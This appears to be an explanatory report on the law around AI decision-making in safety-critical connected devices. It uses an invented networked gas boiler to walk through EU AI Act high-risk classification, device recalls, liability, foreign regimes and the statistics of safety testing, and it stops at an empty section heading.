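# AI decisions in safety-critical connected devices: safety rules, privacy, impact assessment and liability

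## What an AI decision in a safety-critical device is, and who is involved

A connected device, or Internet of Things (IoT) device, is a physical product with sensors and a network link, often with software that its maker can change remotely. A function of such a device is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill someone. Insulin pumps, cars, industrial robots and gas boilers all have safety-critical functions, and in a growing number of these products an AI system makes decisions that a fixed program, a technician or the user used to make. Several bodies of law apply to these products at once: product safety, data protection, accident compensation and, in the EU since 2024, a law on AI. These laws developed separately and sometimes define the same term differently.

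### From sensor to flame

An AI decision is one step in a repeating process inside the device. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (Bezerra, Tadokoro and Ohno, 2026) divides this process into layers for sensing, reasoning and acting. Sensors take measurements, a model uses them to make a choice, and an actuator (the part that acts on the world, such as a valve, a pump or a brake) carries it out. The action changes what the sensors measure next, which creates a feedback loop. A bad reading can therefore cause a bad action that affects the next reading. People can see this happening only if the device has been designed to let them.

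Many devices have such a loop without any AI. A thermostat that opens a valve at 19 degrees follows a rule that a person wrote. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), this capacity to infer separates AI from software that only executes human-written rules. A model that never changes after sale still counts as AI.

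The guidelines also exclude some machine learning, including trivial predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and models that merely speed up or approximate an established optimisation method. A boiler maker could claim the second exclusion by arguing that its software only optimises combustion. That argument looks weak if the model itself picks the fuel mix from patterns nobody wrote down. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

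The most important choice in a gas boiler is how much air to mix with the gas. Engineers describe it with the air ratio λ (lambda), the air supplied divided by the air needed to burn all the gas. A cubic metre of methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, needs about 9.5 cubic metres of air. In *The formula for the air/fuel ratio*, ebm-papst explains that a burner, like a grill, burns its fuel incompletely when it gets too little air, producing soot and carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people cannot see or smell. Boilers therefore run with extra air, at λ above 1. This costs money because the extra air carries heat out through the flue. A system designed to improve efficiency will tend to reduce the extra air, which brings the boiler closer to incomplete combustion.

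Ordinary boilers already manage this trade-off electronically. According to a Viessmann manual on ManualsHive, the control unit passes a small current through the flame. The current peaks at λ = 1 whatever the gas quality, and the unit uses it to hold λ between 1.2 and 1.5. The same current can occur on either side of the peak, with too much air or too little, so the unit has to locate the peak and recalibrates itself regularly. According to a Wolf manual on ManualsLib, the automatic calibration after each start can briefly raise carbon monoxide emissions.

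Commercial control products for power-plant boilers already used machine learning by 2019, according to *Real-Time Boiler Control Optimization with Machine Learning* (2019). More recently, Kir Hromatko, Ileš and colleagues (2026) described a system for a gas power plant in *Artificial intelligence-based predictive fuel blending control for flare gas mitigation*. A neural network estimated the fuel's methane number (its resistance to knocking in the engine) and set the limits for blending, and a second program chose the blend within them. In simulation, this reduced both operating costs and the burning-off of waste gas. However, if the network's estimate were wrong, the second program would choose a blend within the wrong limits.

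This household example and its figures are invented. A housing association lets 400 flats and fits each one with a networked gas boiler. A neural network on each boiler reads the flame current, the temperatures and a carbon monoxide sensor in the flue, and picks λ once a second. A second model, in the cloud, learns when each home is occupied from its hot-water use and thermostat changes, so that the heating can start shortly before people return. Every month the maker sends out an update trained on data from all 400 boilers.

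Suppose the boilers left the factory holding λ at 1.30, and an update lowers it to 1.15 to save gas. Leaves then block an air intake and cut the air supply by 15% before the unit can react. At the old setting, λ falls to about 1.1 and the gas still burns fully, but at the new one it falls to about 0.98 and the boiler starts to produce carbon monoxide. (Real burners can start producing it at a slightly higher λ, because gas and air never mix perfectly.) No part has broken, but the update has reduced the excess air that used to compensate for a blocked intake.

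### Where the model runs, and what an update changes

A model can run on the device, on a computer nearby, or in the cloud (a hosting company's remote servers). Bezerra and colleagues point out that small devices have little computing power and energy for large models, while cloud models depend on a connection that may be slow or absent. The invented boiler therefore controls its fuel mix on the device, because adjusting the flame can't wait for a server, and uses the cloud to learn who is home, which is less urgent.

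Makers do not always divide work between the device and the cloud sensibly. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted Eight Sleep's smart beds, which heat and tilt themselves. The beds had no offline mode, and some stayed hot or stuck in odd positions through the night, according to Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025). Although a hot bed is mostly a nuisance, the case shows that a failure at a company that had no part in designing a device can disable some of its functions. It also shows that choosing what a device does when it loses its connection is a safety decision that someone has to make in advance.

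Remote updates raise a harder problem, because they alter a product that has already passed its checks. In October 2025 some owners of Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids found that their cars could lose drive power on the road without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to an over-the-air update that could leave communication between two onboard computers incomplete, causing one to reset. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, the oldest built in February 2023. Customer reports reached the maker between 10 and 14 October, the regulator told it of more than 200 complaints on the 14th, and it declared a safety defect on the 16th. The maker knew of no accidents or injuries. The update involved ordinary software with no AI, so the risk of an update introducing a defect years after a car is built is not limited to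 AI systems.

Manufacturers can also use automatic updates to fix faults. In 2014 Nest Labs repaired about 440,000 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms this way, according to *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Owners who had never connected their alarms had to connect them to get the update, or switch off the faulty feature by hand.

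The Wolf boiler manual on ManualsLib requires a contractor to test the flue gas after any modification of the combustion circuit board, mixing device, burner or gas valve. An update that lowers λ from 1.30 to 1.15 in 400 flats overnight also changes the combustion, but no contractor is there to measure it. EU law uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that goes too far for the original approval to cover. The EU AI Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

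### Acting, advising and failing to warn

The European Commission distinguishes recommendations, which a person evaluates, from decisions, which take effect without human intervention. A recommendation becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. Failures to warn are a further category that matters for injuries.

Insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves, using readings from a glucose sensor, show what can go wrong when a device acts alone. According to *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), published by the US medical device regulator, the FDA, one software version misread the trend when the sensor link dropped out and glucose stood above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, so the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, although it covered only 63 units. The maker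 told users to turn automatic dosing off and use their programmed profile instead.

A fallback mode can also be hazardous. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), delayed sensor readings could switch 1,080 pumps into a mode that kept giving background and meal doses but stopped correcting high or low glucose. Neither recall record lists machine learning as a cause. The danger came from acting automatically on bad data, and a learned model would be exposed to the same danger.

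When a device only gives advice, the person using it can decide whether to follow it, but this adds little protection if a faulty reading is their only evidence. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* describes certain Abbott sensors that showed glucose levels lower than the true ones, which could lead people to eat too many carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The fault was in the sensors and involved no AI. These figures do not prove that advice is more dangerous than automation, since far more people use such sensors than the pumps above. For someone with a faulty sensor, symptoms that do not match the reading may be the only warning.

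Failures to warn are the easiest to overlook, because nothing visible happens. Nest's alarms let people silence an alert by waving an arm, and movement nearby during a real fire could delay the alarm. In February 2025 the FDA cautioned users of diabetes devices that rely on a smartphone for alerts. AONL (2025), the American association of nurse leaders, reported that users who thought they had set up alerts did not receive or hear them, and that some cases may have contributed to deaths. *Dexcom issues new recall for CGM apps due to safety risk* (Cardiovascular Business) describes a design error in Dexcom's glucose apps that made users miss the message that the sensor had failed.

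The invented boiler acts alone when it lowers λ. It advises when it reports to the housing association that the boiler in flat 212 can wait until spring for its service, and a manager agrees. It fails to warn if the occupancy model marks flat 212 as empty and holds back an alert about rising carbon monoxide while the tenant's sister is asleep there. These differences matter when someone has to prove what caused an injury. In the second case, the manager's judgement also has to be considered, and in the third, the injured person has to show that there should have been a warning.

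### The parties

The boiler maker sells the product and its AI under its own name, which makes it the provider under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A separate model supplier trained the neural network. If the boiler's AI counts as high-risk (the Act's strictly regulated class), *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the maker and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The occupancy model runs on a cloud host's servers.

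An installer fits the boiler and checks it. In Britain this job became more important after a small number of carbon monoxide incidents with newly fitted condensing boilers. Those incidents were the background to *CO and combustion ratio checks using an Electronic Combustion Gas Analyser* (2013), a bulletin from the Gas Safe Register, the official register of gas engineers. The installer's analyser may be the last independent instrument to measure the boiler's flue gas.

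The housing association, which chose and manages the boilers, is probably the deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity. Tenants use the boiler too, but the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. If a family buys the same boiler for its own house, there may be no deployer, and so nobody who has to carry out a deployer's duties.

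Guests, like the sister on the sofa, never bought or agreed to anything. They are affected persons, meaning people whom the device's decisions can harm. The EU AI Act mentions affected persons in its definition of AI literacy, but its list of definitions has no entry for them. It defines "operators", the parties in the business of supplying or using AI, as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The installer and the cloud host are operators only if they take on one of those roles, for instance if the installer also sells the boilers.

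Roles can also change, a point that *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) emphasises. If the housing association put its own brand on a high-risk heating system, or modified it substantially, it could replace the maker as the provider. The maker would then have to cooperate with it, including by telling it about known limitations and failure modes.

Data protection law assigns roles on a different basis. The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. The maker is a controller if it decides to collect occupancy patterns to train its models, and so is the association if it decides to use them to manage heating. To avoid confusion, the part that controls the flame is better called a control unit.

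### Rules before sale, compensation after harm

The law deals with dangerous products in two basic ways. Before a product is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. Either the maker or an independent body carries out the assessment, depending on the product. If the product later injures someone, liability rules determine who must compensate them.

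The two main forms of liability are fault liability, where the injured person must prove that someone was careless, and strict liability, where they need only prove the harm and what caused it. In product cases, strict liability usually also requires proof of a defect, meaning that the product is less safe than people may reasonably expect. If the sister in flat 212 suffers carbon monoxide poisoning, a fault claim requires her to work out whether the maker trained the model badly, the supplier hid a weakness, the installer skipped a test or the association ignored a message, and most of the evidence is on their computers. In a strict claim against the maker, she can argue that a boiler which poisons a sleeping guest is not as safe as people may expect, without finding out who was careless.

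Safety rules before sale and liability after an injury cover each other's weaknesses. The rules can prevent injuries, but they cover one version of a product whose software may later change. Liability applies to whichever version was running when the injury happened, but only if the injured person can bring a claim. A recall happens after sale but can come before any injury. Jeep's maker, FCA US, sent owners its *Important Safety Recall* notice under a US safety statute before it knew of any injury. Passing a conformity assessment usually does not protect a maker from a later claim.

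The main laws, with the question each one answers:

| Law | Where | Question |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU | Does this AI system need special controls? |
| Gas Appliances Regulation | EU | Does the appliance burn gas safely? |
| Machinery Regulation | EU | Is the machine safe for people near it? |
| Cyber Resilience Act | EU | Can the product withstand attack? |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | EU | On what terms may anyone use data about a person? |
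| Product Liability Directive | EU | Who pays when a defective product causes harm? |
| National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act | US | Must the maker recall this vehicle? |
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | US | May this medical device go on sale? |
| State tort law | US | Who pays for an injury? |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | UK | Who pays when a defective product causes harm? |
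| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Is this a high-impact use of AI? |
| Product Liability Act | Japan | Who pays when a defective product causes harm? |
| Product Quality Law | China | What does a maker owe for a defective product? |

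## Finding out which rules apply to a device

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for device makers apply only to high-risk AI systems, so a maker first has to find out whether its system is high-risk. Article 6 gives two ways a system can qualify. Under Article 6(1), it can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or part of one. Under Article 6(2), it can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, where the most important entry for connected devices is critical infrastructure.

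The most detailed guide to Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes a household gas appliance among its examples. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It is still a draft. A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. Uuk (2026) reviewed the Commission's latest work on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November and did not mention a final version. Like the Commission's earlier guidelines on what counts as AI, the final version will not be binding. The draft also predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, so it quotes an older definition of "safety component".

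### Is the product under a listed law?

Annex I of the Act is an exhaustive list of laws. A device meets this condition if one of those laws covers it, whether or not the device is used at home. For example, the Gas Appliances Regulation covers gas boilers. Other laws on the list cover lifts, toys, radio equipment, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

According to the European Commission, AI delivered as a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk on the same terms as AI shipped inside the product. Running on someone else's server therefore does not exempt the invented boiler's cloud model.

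Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. If a product's law is in Section A, as it is for gas appliances and medical devices, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (risk management, data quality, human oversight and so on) apply directly. If it is in Section B, as it is for cars and aircraft, only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and equivalent requirements have to come through the sector's own legislation.

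### Is the AI a safety component, or the product itself?

Sometimes the AI is itself the regulated product. The Commission says this is the case when a company sells the system independently, the system has its own intended purpose, and it falls directly under one of the listed laws. An example would be an app that calculates insulin doses and works with several makes of pump. Nobody has to show that such an app is a safety component, so the July 2026 changes to that term do not help its maker.

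Under Article 3(14), AI that is only part of a product qualifies as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Until July the Act did not define a safety function. Under the European Union's new definition, a component fulfils one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For example, a camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its cell fulfils a safety function.

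The failure test did not change, and it does not depend on what the provider intended. The Omnibus added two paragraphs to Article 6 on how the failure test fits with the intent test. Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if its only function concerns non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation, efficiency or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

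The wording leaves it unclear whether damage to property counts. Suppose a heating scheduler wrongly decides that a flat is empty in a hard frost, and a pipe bursts and ruins the ceiling below. Under the definition alone, danger to property is enough. But Article 6(1a) excludes pure optimisers, and Article 6(1b) brings back only those whose failure would endanger "health and safety", without mentioning property. Read literally, Article 6(1b) does not cover the burst pipe, though a court might well interpret it in line with the definition.

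In the Commission's gas example, AI that tunes combustion in a household appliance to save fuel has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance is built so that a failure of the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. The invented boiler closely matches this example because its neural network sets the air ratio λ, and a bad setting can produce carbon monoxide. The network is therefore a safety component under the failure test, though not under the intent test, and the Omnibus doesn't change either result.

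The classification depends heavily on the design, though. If an ordinary fixed program kept λ within safe limits and shut off the gas when a separate sensor detected carbon monoxide, regardless of the network's output, the boiler's maker could argue that a network failure would only leave the tenant with a cold flat. In the boiler as described, the network itself reads the carbon monoxide sensor in the flue, so the maker cannot argue this. A maker can therefore avoid the high-risk class by adding an independent safeguard, which is a good incentive provided that somebody checks that the safeguard is independent.

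The Commission reads "failure" broadly to include wrong outputs, lost functions, late responses, drift in performance, and problems that start outside the product, such as input in an unexpected format. The danger must be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience is not enough.

The draft contrasts the combustion optimiser with AI that only learns a household's habits and sets a heating schedule, which is not a safety component if the worst it can cause is discomfort or a higher bill. The invented boiler's occupancy model began as that kind of system, but the maker also lets it hold back carbon monoxide alerts in flats it marks as empty, which makes it a safety component. The Commission also warns that thermostats, door locks and child locks can be safety components, depending on their design and on who foreseeably uses them, particularly children and vulnerable people. If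 a housing association has frail tenants, a wrong heating schedule in January could cause them more than discomfort.

### Does the product need outside assessment?

Even a safety component is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act only if the product must undergo conformity assessment by a third party. EU product law builds its assessments from standard modules. In module A, the maker checks its own product. Nearly all the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do this work. Under the Gas Appliances Regulation, a notified body examines the design of a mass-produced boiler and then has a role in checking production, so the boiler meets the third-party condition.

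Some toys, machines and radio equipment fall into a disputed middle group. Their makers may use self-assessment (module A) only if they have followed harmonised standards, the official European standards that carry a presumption of compliance. Many companies assumed that a product they could assess themselves was not "required" to undergo third-party assessment. The Commission disagrees in its draft guidelines because it considers compulsory standards a form of closer scrutiny before sale than ordinary self-assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this interpretation covers substantially more AI systems than a plain reading of the Act would.

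Osborne Clarke has a point about the plain reading, since a check by the maker is not a check by a third party. But the amended Act gives the Commission's reading some support. Under Article 43(3), the maker of a product with high-risk AI keeps any self-assessment option the product law offers. That provision would have little effect if having the option took the product out of the high-risk class.

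Under the same article, the maker can assess itself only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard for AI, on quality management, by October 2026. If the others are not ready in time, makers who planned to assess their own products will need a notified body or common specifications.

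Nearly every connected device contains a radio transmitter, and a device may need outside assessment only because its transmitter might interfere with other users of the spectrum. The Omnibus also added Article 6(1c), under which assessment required solely for risks other than health and safety does not count towards classifying AI as high-risk. Without this provision, a device's Wi-Fi chip might have made its AI high-risk.

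### Six devices classified

The Commission's draft covers four of the functions below: combustion, heating schedules, lane assistance and the robot cell. The answers for the insulin pump and the smoke alarm follow from the text of the law.

| Device and what its AI does | Listed law (section of Annex I) | Safety component? | Third-party assessment? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler: sets the air ratio | Gas Appliances Regulation (A) | Yes, because of what failure could do | Yes | Yes |
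| Heating scheduler: learns routines | Radio Equipment Directive (A), if sold as a thermostat | No, if failure only costs comfort or money | Makes no difference | No |
| Insulin pump: adjusts doses | Medical Devices Regulation (A) | Yes, because of what failure could do | Yes | Yes |
| Car: keeps to its lane | Vehicle approval laws (B) | Yes, because of what failure could do | Yes | Yes, but the AI requirements come through vehicle law |
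| Factory robot: stops when it detects a person | Machinery Regulation (B) | Yes, by intended purpose | Yes, for the machine types that Regulation singles out | Yes, but the AI requirements come through machinery law |
| Smart smoke alarm: decides whether smoke means fire | Radio Equipment Directive (A) | Yes, by intended purpose | Not for safety | Probably not |

Oddly, an AI system that decides whether to sound a smoke alarm is not high-risk, while one that reduces the gas bill is. The alarm exists to prevent deaths, so its AI has a safety function on any reading. But the Commission notes that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, even without using harmonised standards. Under Article 6(1c), a notified body's involvement does not count if it is due to the radio. A separate EU law on construction products requires independent certification of how well household smoke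 alarms detect smoke, but Annex I does not list that law. A similar model would be high-risk if the maker built it into the boiler as a carbon monoxide cut-off.

The alarm and the scheduler are still subject to ordinary product safety law, the Cyber Resilience Act for connected products and, if they process personal data, the GDPR. The AI Act's extra layer of rules does not apply to them.

### Machinery moves to Section B

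Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A, so the maker of a robot with an AI safety component would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union moved machinery to Section B to remove the overlap. The robot's AI can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly.

In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it, and that Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

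If the delegated acts are late, neither law will contain the full AI requirements for machines for a time, although the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules will still apply. The list of articles to copy over also leaves out Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers. A factory that runs the robot would then have no deployer duties under the AI Act, and would be responsible for its use mainly under workplace safety law. That may be adequate, since employers already have to protect workers from machines, but workplace law was not written with learned models in mind.

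### Critical infrastructure

Annex III, point 2 covers AI that a provider intends as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system can fall into this class even if no product law covers it and it needs no third-party assessment. However, Osborne Clarke explains that the Commission's draft limits this point to systems deployed by a "critical entity". Governments designate these organisations under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running.

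On that reading, the housing association's boilers stay outside point 2, because a landlord of 400 flats is very unlikely to be on a government's list. A district heating company might be on it, and if so, a neural network it used to keep the pressure in its pipes within safe limits would be high-risk even with no gas appliance involved. The draft's approach gives deployers certainty, because they can find out whether they are designated entities. However, it leaves out smaller, undesignated heating companies, where the same network could do the same harm to the people nearest to it.

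Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if its provider declares that it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. Article 6(1) systems have no such exemption. Osborne Clarke describes the exemption as narrow. It is unavailable if the system profiles people, and a provider who uses it must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. If a system qualifies under both Article 6(1) and Annex III, and its product law is in Section A, it follows that law's assessment procedure.

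### When the duties start

Summaries of the AI Act's new timetable disagree on some details, so it is safer to rely on the published text. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, a delay of twelve months. The stated reasons are that standards are late and that countries have been slow to set up the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

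Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was sold before that date. If the invented boiler goes on sale in 2027, its maker can keep selling it after August 2028 without complying with the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same.

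The condition about significant changes will be difficult to apply to a boiler that receives a retrained model every month. An update that cuts the boiler's excess air leaves the hardware alone, but it would be hard to call the change insignificant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant change, which could matter if the landlord is a city council.

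### The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea

The United States has no equivalent of Article 6. Congress divided products among agencies long before AI, and the same neural network is subject to different rules depending on the product it is installed in. Software that sets insulin doses needs the FDA's permission before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which NHTSA enforces afterwards through investigations and recalls. The CPSC covers household products, including boilers. It generally does not approve products before sale but can set mandatory standards and seek recalls. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration is the main federal body for factory robots, and its rules bind the employer, not the robot's maker.

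Whether the FDA regulates a product as a medical device depends heavily on what the product is for. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's "general wellness" policy also covers hardware if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. A bed that tracks sleep can qualify, but an insulin pump can't because it treats a disease and delivers a drug through the skin.

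In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, that a feature estimating blood pressure made its product a medical device, even though the company presented it as a wellness feature. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure, however the feature is marketed. In January 2026 the agency loosened its policy to give more weight to the maker's stated purpose, so some non-invasive wearables can now report such readings if their makers offer them for wellness only.

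Britain also relies on existing regulators. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices, the Health and Safety Executive covers machinery at work, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards covers consumer products. In 2023 the government asked regulators to apply five common principles for AI within their existing powers, and did not create a high-risk class of AI. A British boiler with a neural network still needs outside assessment under the UK's gas appliance rules, but the neural network does not put it in a separate legal category. The main exception is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles.

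South Korea's rules are closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places extra duties on "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if it is used in a listed field and could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The fields include energy supply, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, transport, hiring and lending. Companies must check for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

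Korea's list is organised by field and does not depend on what the component does inside the product or on third-party assessment. That makes it simpler, but it classifies the six devices differently. The insulin pump fits under medical devices, and a self-driving car under transport. A household boiler fits only if "energy supply" covers a flat's own heating, which seems doubtful, and a factory robot does not obviously fit anywhere. To limit duplication, Korea also allows a company that has already taken equivalent measures under certain other laws to count as having met the duties for high-impact AI.

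### Does the narrower EU test go too far?

The main argument for narrowing the EU test is that it avoids duplicated work. A boiler maker already analyses hazards, keeps technical files and pays a notified body to examine them. If every AI feature inside the boiler were classed as high-risk, the maker would have to do a second round of paperwork for the scheduler too, with little gain in safety. The European Union gave this as its reason for the new definition, arguing that the old wording risked covering systems that weren't risky enough to justify it.

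Most of the savings, however, come from other parts of the Omnibus. Where a Section A product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be cut back. The existing assessment of a Section A product includes the check on its AI, and meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. These measures reduce duplicated work without changing which systems count as high-risk, so reducing paperwork is a better reason for them than for a narrower definition.

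The main objection to the intent test is that the provider writes the documents that fix the intended purpose. Under that test alone, a company could escape the rules by describing a feature that prevents burns as a "comfort function". The European Commission tries to limit this by not letting providers rely on terms of service that exclude a high-risk use if their examples, marketing or product positioning promote that use. The FDA took a similar approach to WHOOP. But this only works when a company's public material contradicts its disclaimer, which a careful company will avoid.

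The failure test is better because calling something a comfort function does not change what happens when it breaks. The network in the invented boiler is still a safety component even if the maker describes it as an energy saver in every published document.

One weakness of the test is that the maker produces the evidence, which consists of the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. A notified body sees this evidence for the boiler, but when a maker assesses a product alone, outsiders might not see it until someone has been hurt. A provider that uses the Annex III exit must register its system, but a maker that decides its AI is not a safety component under Article 6(1) has no such duty. Market surveillance authorities may therefore never learn of the decision.

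It is also unclear whether "failure" covers an AI that works as designed. When the update reduces the boiler's safety margin, the network is doing what its maker trained it to do. The boiler is high-risk anyway, because a cruder failure of the same network could also produce carbon monoxide. But a product whose only danger comes from working as designed might not count as high-risk, unless the final guidelines or a court interpret "malfunctioning" to include an AI correctly optimising for a bad objective.

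## Showing that the device is safe before sale

Before selling a high-risk device, a maker has to show that it is safe enough. Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set out the requirements. For a product like the invented boiler, they apply from August 2028, alongside the Gas Appliances Regulation. In practice, the work follows a different order from the articles. The maker first lists the hazards, then decides how rare a dangerous failure has to be, chooses data and tests, adds a safeguard that does not depend on the AI, documents the result and submits it for assessment.

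### Listing the hazards

The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, describes risk management as a process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluate those that could arise from intended use or foreseeable misuse. For the boiler, the risks include leaves in the air intake and a tenant taping over a vent to stop a draught.

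The list also has to include cases where the network works as designed. Article 9 covers any risk the system can pose in intended use, whether or not such an AI can count as "failing". An update that reduces the excess air to save gas needs the same analysis as a broken valve.

Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with the risks. The maker must first design them out as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give deployers the information they need. So if the maker can build in a lower limit on the air ratio λ, a warning in the manual is not enough.

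### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" and that the provider test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined beforehand, but the article gives no number for acceptable risk. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a summary from a project that supports standards experts, the draft European standard on risk management also makes providers set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

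It makes sense to let makers set their own failure threshold, since a failure rate that is fine for a heating scheduler would be reckless for a car. But a maker can then pick a threshold that its network already meets. The main protection is the requirement to define the threshold in advance, which gives an assessor grounds to ask when the maker chose it.

Older standards provide a scale for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly), has four integrity levels for safety functions that operate continuously. Level 2 allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in 10 million, and level 3 allows between one in 10 million and one in 100 million.

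Suppose the maker aims for the boundary between the two, one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, where a dangerous failure means that the boiler produces too much carbon monoxide and keeps running. (This target and the other boiler figures below are invented.) If the maker sells 200,000 boilers and all of them stay switched on, they run for about 1.75 billion hours a year, and the target allows about 175 dangerous failures in that time. Most might injure nobody, because the flue would carry the gas outside. Still, estimating how many people are at risk requires the number of devices as well as the failure rate per device.

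### How much testing the rate requires

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the maker needs a failure-free run long enough that a device failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

For one failure in 10 million hours, T is 30 million hours. How long that takes depends on how many boilers are running:

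| Boilers running without a dangerous failure | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50 on test benches | 68 years |
| 400, in the housing association's flats | 8.6 years |
| 3,400 homes | 1 year |
| 200,000 homes | 150 hours, or about six days |

A single dangerous failure during the run raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 47 million hours.

The last row requires 200,000 boilers in homes, which a maker does not have before it has sold any. It could run a large trial instead, because the European Union extended Article 60 of the AI Act in July 2026 to let makers of products covered by Section A laws, such as gas appliances, test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale. Such a test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six. A maker that tested for the full year would need about 3,400 homes, and the people in them would have to agree to live with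 an unproven boiler.

The calculation also makes three assumptions that are doubtful for a boiler. The first is that test conditions resemble later use, but six days in July include no frost and few blocked intakes. The second is that the failure rate stays constant, but fans wear and sensors drift, so a week of testing new boilers is weak evidence about their tenth winter. The third is that someone notices every dangerous failure, which is far from certain with a gas that people cannot see or smell.

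The weakest assumption is that boilers fail independently of one another. That is reasonable for a cracked part, which affects one flat, but a faulty update reaches all 200,000 boilers, perhaps in one night, and gives them all the same weakness. Thirty million hours without a dangerous failure on last month's version are very little evidence that this month's is safe. The evidence about this kind of failure depends on the number of updates, which is small. After two years of monthly updates, with none of the 24 dangerous, the same reasoning supports only the claim that fewer than about 12% of updates are dangerous. Even that claim assumes the next update is similar to the earlier ones.

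### Choosing data and tests

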